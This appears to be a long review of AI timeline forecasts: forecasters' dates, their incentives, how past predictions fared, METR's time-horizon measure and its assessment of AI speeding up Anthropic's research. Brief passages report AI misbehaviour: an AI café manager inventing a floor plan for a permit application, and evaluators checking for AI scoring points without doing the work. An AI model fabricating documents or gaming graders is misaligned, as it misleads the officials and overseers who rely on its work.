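She takes earlier dates seriously because the evidence against them has gone, which is a weaker reason than having evidence for them. In January 2026 she predicted that by December AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In February a new model was already estimated to reach about 12 hours on this measure, although the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she wrote that no solid trend now rules out full automation of AI research that year. She gave it a 10% chance, and thought it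 much more likely within three to five years. Christiano made the same point in March.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research, uses a similar definition of parity, and his median forecast for reaching it is early 2031. In April, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he gave parity a 30% chance by the end of 2028. He gave full automation, where firing every human would slow research by only about 5%, a 26% chance, up from about 15%. A month later, Clark gave something similar more than twice that chance.

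Greenblatt changed his mind because of AI's performance on large software projects whose results are easy to check. An AI can write its own tests and keep revising until it passes them, so individual mistakes matter little. On two such projects, AI did what looked to him like three to twelve months of human work. But when he asked it to improve a piece of AI research that experts had already optimised, it made a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress, because it was bad at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue. Greenblatt calls this a lack of taste, and thinks taste is improving considerably more slowly than AI's other abilities. He would forecast earlier dates if he thought research were mostly engineering.

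He also explains why the gap between his median dates can mislead. His median for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything is around the middle of 2034, about three and a half years after his median for parity. But if parity arrives before 2035, he expects the second step to take only about 1.75 years. The gap between the medians is longer because each step has a small chance of taking a very long time, and when two such delays add up, the median of the total is later than the sum of the two medians. Parity in 2028 would therefore be a reason to expect the next milestone around 2030 or sooner.

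Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, has moved to earlier dates since retracting his claim of a slump. By July he thought fully automated AI research was imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028. He also saw a very real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s, for four reasons:

- Nobody knows how many of a researcher's skills AI needs before it can improve itself unaided.
- Some necessary abilities, such as original insight or learning from few examples, may be hard to reach with current methods.
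- Training on tasks with checkable answers may do little for other kinds of work.
- Automated researchers may sit waiting for compute, so that replacing the whole staff only doubles the rate of progress.

Wiblin gives particular weight to attempts to have AI run real businesses. An AI manager in charge of a Stockholm café found suppliers and hired two baristas. It also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs, though the café could not cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. He says a profitable AI-run shop would change his mind a good deal, but a mathematical result from May of that year had not changed it much.

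The programmer Andrej Karpathy changed his mind faster than anyone else here, but about how useful AI agents are rather than when AGI will arrive. In October 2025 he called agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade. Two months later he wrote that coding agents were a "powerful alien tool" that was remaking his profession.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, has a later median than that scenario might suggest. In *My AI Opinions*, an undated post on Astral Codex Ten, he gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. His early dates come from extending the trend in time horizons, and his later ones from the chance that compute runs short or that AI lacks something but its other faults currently hide the gap. He separately gives even odds that AI will actually do half of those jobs within ten years of becoming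 able to. Adding the two medians gives 2044, though by Greenblatt's argument the true median is probably somewhat later.

### Later dates and slower effects

Toby Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years from March 2026. He gives about a one-in-five chance that it arrives in the first five years. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has the latest median among these forecasters. In 2025 he gave 2045 for the full automation of remote work, which was earlier than his 2023 forecast. Forethought cites the 2045 forecast as an example of long timelines.

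Gary Marcus rules out AGI this decade. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) compares Hassabis's statements from January with those from a few months later, and sides with the earlier statements. In January, Hassabis argued that AGI must match the most creative scientists and artists, and control a body as well as an athlete does. He thought solving mathematical problems counted for much less than posing an important new one. The proofs of autumn 2026 are far more impressive than anything available in January, but they don't meet that standard because they mostly settle questions that people had already asked. The standard is also much higher than transformative AI requires. A system could double the pace of science without an athlete's physical control, so transformative AI could arrive this decade even if Marcus is right about AGI.

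Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a stronger case for gradual change in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), because it does not depend on AI progress slowing. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from people who forecast much earlier dates. Greenblatt's findings about taste and Wiblin's about the café both show AI doing much worse at open-ended work than at tasks with checkable answers. This autumn's mathematics was mostly checkable work. Alexander's ten-year median for adoption also shows that a forecaster can expect the technology to arrive fairly early but take effect slowly.

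The argument for gradual change is more convincing about employment and economic growth than about when an AI company no longer needs its own researchers, which does not depend on wide adoption. An AI company can reorganise itself around its own models much faster than a hospital can, and Anthropic reports that Claude already writes 80% of the company's code. If automated research worked inside one company, the danger Christiano describes could follow before most employers had changed anything.

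The table puts these forecasts side by side, roughly from the earliest to the latest.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Early probability | Median or expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | Before 2028 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence, if developers do not slow down | About 33% within a year | Not given |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI capable of fully autonomous research and development | Over 60% by end of 2028 | By end of 2028 |
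| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI with all human cognitive abilities | Not given | 2028 or 2029 |
| Amodei | February 2026 | AI like a country of geniuses in a data centre | 90% within ten years | Within a few years |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | Not given | By 2030 |
| Wiblin | July 2026 | Fully automated AI research | "Plausible" in 2028 | None; mid-2030s still a real chance |
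| Cotra | Early 2026 | Parity in AI research | 10% in 2026, for full automation | Early 2030 |
| Greenblatt | April 2026 | Parity in AI research | 30% by end of 2028 | Early 2031 |
| Alexander | Undated | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027 | 2034 |
| Ord | March 2026 | Transformative AI | About 20% within five years | 2038 |
| Erdil | 2025 | Full automation of remote work | Not given | 2045 |
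| Marcus | Mid-2026 | AGI, including physical skill | None before 2030 | Not given |

### Company leaders' incentives

Four of the six earliest forecasts come from people who run or co-founded AI companies. Forecasting an early date helps these companies raise money, recruit staff and get governments' attention. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. This is a reason to give his comments on particular obstacles more weight than phrases like "it's soon", though he may still believe his date.

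One possible check on leaders' forecasts is whether they spend as if they believed them. Anthropic's purchases of compute look cautious for a company whose head, Amodei, expects a country of geniuses within a few years. But Mowshowitz points out that when revenue is growing tenfold a year, a company that buys for next year's demand may go bankrupt if it gets the timing wrong. Even someone who thought arrival in 2027 was 60% likely would be foolish to bet the whole company on it. The spending is therefore good evidence that Amodei isn't certain of his date, but little evidence of whether he thinks it likely.

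Leaders also say things that could cost them money. By September 2026 Amodei was calling for companies to slow the release of their most advanced models, and Wiblin notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis all want the world to be able to coordinate a pause. Warnings about a product's power are probably partly advertising, but that doesn't easily explain why leaders would invite governments to restrict the product.

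Critics and safety groups have interests too. Infobae reports Gizmodo's observation that some AI safety organisations raise money and that urgency helps them do it, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to leave the explanation there. A writer known for scepticism also has a reputation to protect. Since all sides have interests, it is more useful to see whether people with less at stake agree. Greenblatt, who does not work for an AI company, examined Anthropic's official forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in November 2025. He expected the forecast to be clearly refuted by mid-2027, but he also expected AI by then to manage a full day's work for a research engineer more often than not. By July 2026, the best models had already passed that length on METR's software tasks, which are tidier than real work.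 Anthropic's date still looks too early, though Greenblatt probably underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

### Ord's case for a broad forecast

Ord thinks people should not pick a side in this disagreement, for two reasons. First, well-informed people still disagree after seeing much the same evidence. Anyone who confidently names a narrow range of years must therefore believe that equally capable people who disagree are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly, although between two equals that happens half the time. Second, many of the people who disagree, including Kokotajlo, have broad forecasts themselves, so a reader who adopted any one of those forecasts would still have a wide range.

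Some people in this dispute may be better informed than others. People inside the companies see unreleased models and unpublished experiments, and Wiblin suspects the companies know more than outsiders about how far training on checkable tasks helps with other work. If so, insiders' opinions should count for more.

Suppose insiders give a 60% chance of arrival by the end of 2030 and outsiders give 10%. Equal weights produce an average of 35%. If insiders count three times as much, the average is 48%, and if they count nine times as much, it is 55%. The weighting therefore affects the median a great deal, but even the heaviest weighting here leaves a 45% chance of a later date. Inside information would justify a narrow forecast only if the insiders' own forecasts were narrow, and they mostly are not. Hassabis had his company's information in both January and October, yet his forecast moved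 by about four years.

In the one direct test so far of what insiders know, three METR researchers spent weeks at Anthropic examining private data about the pace of its progress, much of which they could not publish. The private data agreed with the noisy public benchmarks, which Mowshowitz said was to be expected. The finding suggests that outsiders who follow the public evidence closely are at less of a disadvantage than they might fear, at least on how fast AI is improving. But it covers only one company, and it does not show whether Anthropic knows more about the obstacles that remain.

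A more serious problem for Ord is that the forecasters are not independent. Cotra works at METR, and nearly all of the forecasters with early dates rely on METR's measurements. The AI Futures Project used a private estimate by Greenblatt as one input when it estimated how much AI was speeding up programming (*Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, 2026). Because the forecasters share data and read each other's posts, their agreement on dates around 2030 is weaker evidence than it looks. This favours a broad forecast, but it also means that nobody should settle the matter by counting names on each side.

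Ord wrote in March, before the autumn news that changed several people's minds. Those changes give a rough measure of how strong the new evidence is. Infobae reports that Christiano's probability of a sustained acceleration rose from 50% to about two thirds in two months, which doubled his odds from 1:1 to 2:1. Legg's move from 50% to 65% is almost as large, and took his odds to nearly 1.9:1. If Ord also doubled his odds of transformative AI within five years, they would go from 1:4 to 1:2, and his probability would rise from 20% to about 33%. He would still give a two-thirds chance that it takes longer than five years. This is only a guide, because the forecasts are of different events.

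The new evidence also weakens some of Wiblin's reasons for delay more than others. METR's doubled pace already includes the effects of limited compute, so a shortage of compute is less likely to cancel out most of the benefit of automated research. Christiano cites a test of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI did fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year ago and does around 40% now, so improvement is not confined to mathematics and code. But most of those jobs have a clear brief and a definite end. Neither result shows that AI has a good researcher's sense of which idea to try next, and Greenblatt and Wiblin both regard the lack of that sense as one of the main things that could hold AI back.

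Ord's conclusion that a forecast should be broad still holds, but after autumn 2026 a forecast should put more probability on the next five years than his did. A 10% chance of transformative AI by March 2029 now looks too low. It is less clear how much the far end of his range should shrink. Faster progress makes a delay of several decades less likely if the current method can reach transformative AI, but it is much weaker evidence against such a delay if the method cannot.

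## How earlier forecasts turned out

It is too early to score forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, but many forecasts of AI test scores, revenue and scientific results, made one to four years ahead, can now be checked. Most groups underestimated AI progress. Company leaders and *AI 2027* more often predicted developments too early, though usually not by much.

### Test scores and mathematics

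The oldest of these forecasts come from a 2022 tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject specialists. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On four measures of AI progress, specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. The largest error was on AI's gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which specialists had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

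The forecasters were not pessimistic about all technology. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the specialists' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individually, neither superforecasters nor specialists beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

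A more enthusiastic group did better over a single year. The website AI Digest recruited 421 forecasters around the start of 2025, mostly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts with what happened.

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
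| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% (72% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
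| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The figures in brackets include o3, an OpenAI model whose scores came out around the time of the survey. On the five benchmarks, the forecasters were close on two, too high on one and too low on two. Their largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Some had based their forecasts on how hard the contests were instead of extending the trend, and many thought companies would avoid reporting scores that made their models look dangerous.

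Todd reviewed a longer period, the 18 months to October 2026, and found larger errors. He compared forecasts from superforecasters, the general public, AI experts, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's formal forecasts date from August 2025, when he joined the LEAP panel.

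| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most panellists lower | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming), end of 2026 | Todd 23%, the average panellist well below | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most people 3 hours, Todd 6 hours | 3 hours in spring 2026 |
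| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most people 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. His forecast of 32% was lower than the 40% predicted by participants in the AI Digest survey, even though they made their forecast months before he did and for a date a year earlier. Todd was not a sceptic, and many readers had accused him of believing company hype when he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

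He gives two reasons for the error. In 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, but steady progress tends to multiply a low score, so the step after 10% is more like 20% than 12%. He says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

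The LEAP panel was still forecasting slow progress in spring 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest software task that an AI could complete 80% of the time took a skilled person an hour and a half. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long that task would be by the end of the year, and the median answers were 3 hours from the public, 3.4 from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. The experts did not expect it to reach eight hours until 2030. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months of the year left, that exceeded the public's median and was within 25 minutes of the experts' and superforecasters' medians.

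The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, in a later round of the survey by Grace and colleagues, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027, assuming a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the progress. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

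### Revenue and effects on society

Forecasters have predicted AI's effects less accurately than its test scores, and have erred in both directions. The AI Digest group expected $16 billion of revenue, and the companies took in nearly twice as much. The forecast was too low partly because it started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion for revenue at the end of 2024, which Epoch AI puts at about $6.4 billion. But revenue also grew 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents assumed it would double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

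*AI 2027*, a scenario many readers thought extreme, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's figure for that month at around $65 billion. His forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by December may prove too high. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an October TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below the company's own earlier projections.

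The AI Digest survey also covered OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its own models were. Respondents correctly thought it more likely than not that the ratings for hacking and for acting autonomously would rise. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons would rise from "medium" to "high", and it did. Many had argued that a model could not invent a truly new threat. They had not expected models to help novices much, but such help was enough to meet OpenAI's threshold.

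The same people overestimated public alarm by a factor of about three. The AI Futures Project also overestimated public attention in *AI 2027*. In August 2026 the group called this its biggest predictive error, though it suspects it chose a poor survey question to measure attention. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

### Forecasts that came too early

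Several company leaders have made predictions that did not come true by the dates they named. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts as missed Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and a prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce that year. It also counts as missed Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and a much older one by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. Of the ledger's five settled forecasts, only the one about the Olympiad gold medal came true. The site picks the loudest predictions it can find, so this record is not a fair estimate of how often leaders are right.

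Some of these forecasts missed by much less than others. Amodei's was roughly right for his own company, Anthropic, within a year or so of his date, but wrong for the rest of the world. In January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding product said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Observer, 2026), though Anthropic's own figure is 80%.

Todd's rule of thumb for such claims is that something a leader says will happen in six months can be expected in six to 18. In January 2026, Amodei said AI was six to 12 months from doing most software engineering from start to finish. Todd's rule would put that between July 2026 and early 2029. For Hassabis's forecast of AGI in two to three years, the rule gives a range of 2028 to 2035, although a rule based on short deadlines for particular products may not hold for AGI.

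Forecasts in published reports are easier to check because the writers cannot choose afterwards which ones to remember. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the year ahead. Of the 69 made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the main claims of a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track and the claim that freely available models would fade as clearly wrong. The other four are open or too early to grade.

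*AI 2027* has had the most thorough grading, though by its own authors. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were far behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 against a predicted 85%.

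The group then used this pace to revise the scenario's dates. The scenario came out in April 2025 and had AI take over coding at the start of 2027, about 21 months later. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the date to December 2027. The arrival of superintelligence moves from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The group also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, and after allowing for that it gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

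The 65% is an average over categories such as revenue and compute. The mean of the individual predictions is higher, at 75%, and the median is 84%, but the authors distrusted those figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* explains that they raised the estimate to 70–90% in August. Part of that rise came from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had included the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified. In the same update, the authors admitted that the scenario was wrong about China, which had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and about American AI companies, which were less secure than it supposed.

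By November the group thought that, if METR's estimates were right, AI was speeding up its own development five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance, according to Lifland and colleagues. Other specialists had not expected it either. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). METR's central estimate for the overall acceleration at Anthropic was about 2 times, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times.

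### Whether a slow forecaster should move the date

A forecaster's short-term record is a poor guide to whether to trust their long-term date. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's views on the risk of human extinction by 2100. Epoch AI's comparison was about timing rather than risk. The AI Digest respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 made very slightly more accurate forecasts for 2025 than those who expected them sooner, but the difference could easily have been chance.

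Whether a forecaster who was wrong should change their date depends on how they arrived at it. Suppose someone expects AI to replace a company's programmers after the length of task it can manage has doubled eight more times. If each doubling takes seven months, that is 56 months away. If each takes only four, it is 32 months away, and the forecaster has to move the date two years earlier. The same applies to anyone who reached a late date by projecting a slow trend.

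Epoch AI points out that Ege Erdil and Eli Lifland disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about what the scores mean. Someone who, like Erdil, always expected AI to do very well on tests and still struggle at work learns little from a score of 94% on FrontierMath. Even RE-Bench, which METR built to track the automation of AI research, consists of tidy problems with quick feedback, while real research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs going on at once.

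Evidence from inside the companies gives this view some support. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the models managed tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's upward adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of the gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on generally skilled programmers, while an expert in a particular field may be up to ten times faster. That leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. Naam also finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October, which is harder to attribute to a difference in measurement.

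AI revenue, however, has been higher than even people with early timelines expected. Since customers do not pay for test scores, this is the best evidence in these reviews that AI has become more useful as well as better at tests.

The misses are not separate pieces of evidence. Better reinforcement learning could have raised scores in mathematics, programming and computer use together, and better programming then sold more subscriptions. Ord gives a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, or odds of 1 to 4. If each of five misses were twice as likely when arrival is near, independent misses would double those odds five times, to 32 to 4, or 89%. Five misses with a single cause would double them only once, to 2 to 4, or 33%. The second figure is much closer to the truth, though revenue probably deserves a little extra weight because it also depends on whether people find a use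 for the product.

Forecasters may also overreact. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025, partly because progress looked slow, then moved them earlier in spring 2026 and again in November. Mowshowitz warns that when growth is exponential, a small change in its rate can shift the forecast date dramatically. He also thinks many of the people who revised their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier. A forecaster who repeatedly has to revise in the same direction is probably adjusting too little each time.

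On balance, people who forecast late dates because they expected AI's abilities to improve slowly should move those dates earlier. They should make a larger change for the automation of AI research than for changes across the economy, where the cautious forecasts have held up. People who never thought test scores meant much can reasonably change their forecasts less, but they need to explain AI companies' revenue.

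A more direct test is due in 2030. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and specialists gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the specialists by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09 (99 ÷ 91), which is almost no evidence.

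## Measured progress and its speed-up

Most early forecasts rest on two public measures of progress, the length of task that AI can complete and an index that combines its scores on many tests. Both have risen faster since 2024. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, instead uses the company's private records. It estimates that the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with the work.

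### How METR times tasks

AI systems soon get nearly full marks on any new benchmark, and scores on its harder replacement are not comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR avoided this problem in March 2025 by measuring how long each task takes a skilled person, which put tasks of very different difficulty on one scale. The tasks ranged from small steps in a programmer's work, which took between 1 and 30 seconds, to research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours. A single chart could then cover models from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to those that write complex programs.

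METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Contractors first do the tasks as fast as they can, using the same instructions the AI will get. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. When there are no reliable timings, experts estimate the length.

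The AI then attempts each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers look for cases where the AI got the points without doing the work. The evaluators fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, which shows the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

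The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take a person. The AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

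Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists several later results.

| Model | When METR added it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

From 2019 to 2024, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Metavert estimates that it has since grown about tenfold a year, doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before. It grew even faster between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, but two models are a poor basis for a trend, especially since the estimate for Opus 4.6 has a wide margin of error.

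### From a day's work to a month's

A working month is about 168 hours, so a month-long task is 21 times as long as one that takes an eight-hour working day. Going from day-long to month-long tasks requires 4.4 doublings (2 to the power of 4.4 is about 21). That would take 31 months at seven months per doubling, or 18 months at four.

The 50% horizon passed eight hours in about February 2026. The early Mythos model reached an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in May, which is 5.8 doublings short of a month of work.

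| Month-long software tasks | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | about September 2028 | about August 2027 |
| 80% success | about September 2029 | about April 2028 |

These dates assume that the trend continues. The measurements show no slowdown so far, but they cannot show how far away one is. An exponential curve fits the results from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line does. However, a curve that eventually levels off would look almost the same in its early stages, and METR points out that tiny differences in the data would then give wildly different ceilings.

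### What the time horizon leaves out

The tasks are much tidier than most jobs because each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can check. AI does worse on messier tasks and scores substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work. In an example from March 2026 in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

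The human times also come from contractors who are new to a project and need longer than its regular staff. A task that counts as two hours might take them far less time if they worked on the project every day.

A 50% success rate is enough when failures are easy to spot and tasks are easy to retry, but not when nobody can tell good work from bad. The early Mythos model's 80% horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. A 99% horizon would be even more informative about work that must be reliable, but measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. If that is right, requiring more reliability delays when AI can do tasks of a given length, but the delay does not grow from year to year.

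The tasks have become too short as well. In January 2026, even after adding longer ones, METR admitted that the newest models could do all but a few, and by May it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. It has also worked with Epoch AI on MirrorCode, a project that, according to 4o4-ai, examines whether AI can already complete some tasks that take people weeks.

Nearly all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Follow-up work in other fields found similar exponential growth, but from different starting levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a model that can complete 16-hour programming tasks may manage only minutes-long tasks in another field.

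Most of these faults affect the length of the horizon more than its growth rate. If regular staff are always five times as fast as contractors, the horizon for their work is a fifth as long but doubles just as often. At four months per doubling, a fivefold error shifts a forecast date by about nine months. The growth rate would be misleading only if the gap between test tasks and real work were widening, as Naam thinks it is at OpenAI.

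### The capabilities index

Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) depends less on any one set of tasks. It uses whatever scores are available to estimate the difficulty of many benchmarks and the ability of many models at the same time. An examiner could rank pupils who took different exams in much the same way, if enough of them had some exams in common.

The index's drawback is that its points have no natural meaning. As with IQ, the distance between two scores depends on the statistical model's assumptions. "The pace of progress has doubled" means that the best score now rises twice as many points a year, and stretching one part of the scale would change that result.

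Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in four measures of progress since 2023 and found strong evidence of it in three of them: the index, the time horizon, and a separate index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines fitted the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact rate. The agreement between the three measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because they cover many of the same models, and training aimed at tests of this kind could raise all three at once.

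Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI, which includes models it has never released. METR used the AECI for the published part of its assessment.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's study ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal records of test scores, training compute, staff numbers and Anthropic's use of AI. Zvi Mowshowitz relates that the team also saw forecasts for a future model and data on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms. Anthropic turned down a few requests as too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team worked entirely from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

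The AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On the fitted trend, the score now climbs about 29 points a year, so the earlier rate must have been about 15. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's comparison that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it. A speed-up this large is surprising, because each improvement to AI tends to be harder to find than the last and progress also depends on growing compute. To double the pace without faster growth in compute, a company would need far more of something else, such as research labour.

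Three of the models behind this estimate are better than any public model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says their training finished between July and October 2026. METR placed such models on the chart by the date when most employees could use them. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 times alongside Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the new figure is higher because it includes the latest unreleased models.

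The team based its overall conclusion on more than the index. Most members thought that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were getting better at clearly specified tasks at roughly double their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

Anthropic's training compute was growing both before and after progress sped up, so compute could explain the change only if it had started growing faster. METR, which had Anthropic's figures for training compute in many parts of the process, was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because the figures are secret.

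The evaluators also looked for anything likely to slow progress over the next 12 months, and found no significant limit in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments. This is some evidence against a stall at Anthropic before late 2027, but it is not strong, because the team changed its mind about the likely limits several times as it learned more and said it was not confident in its final view.

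### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR's best guess was that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of improvement has doubled, then without AI's help it would be 1.2 times the old pace. The 80% is a subjective judgement, and the team thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

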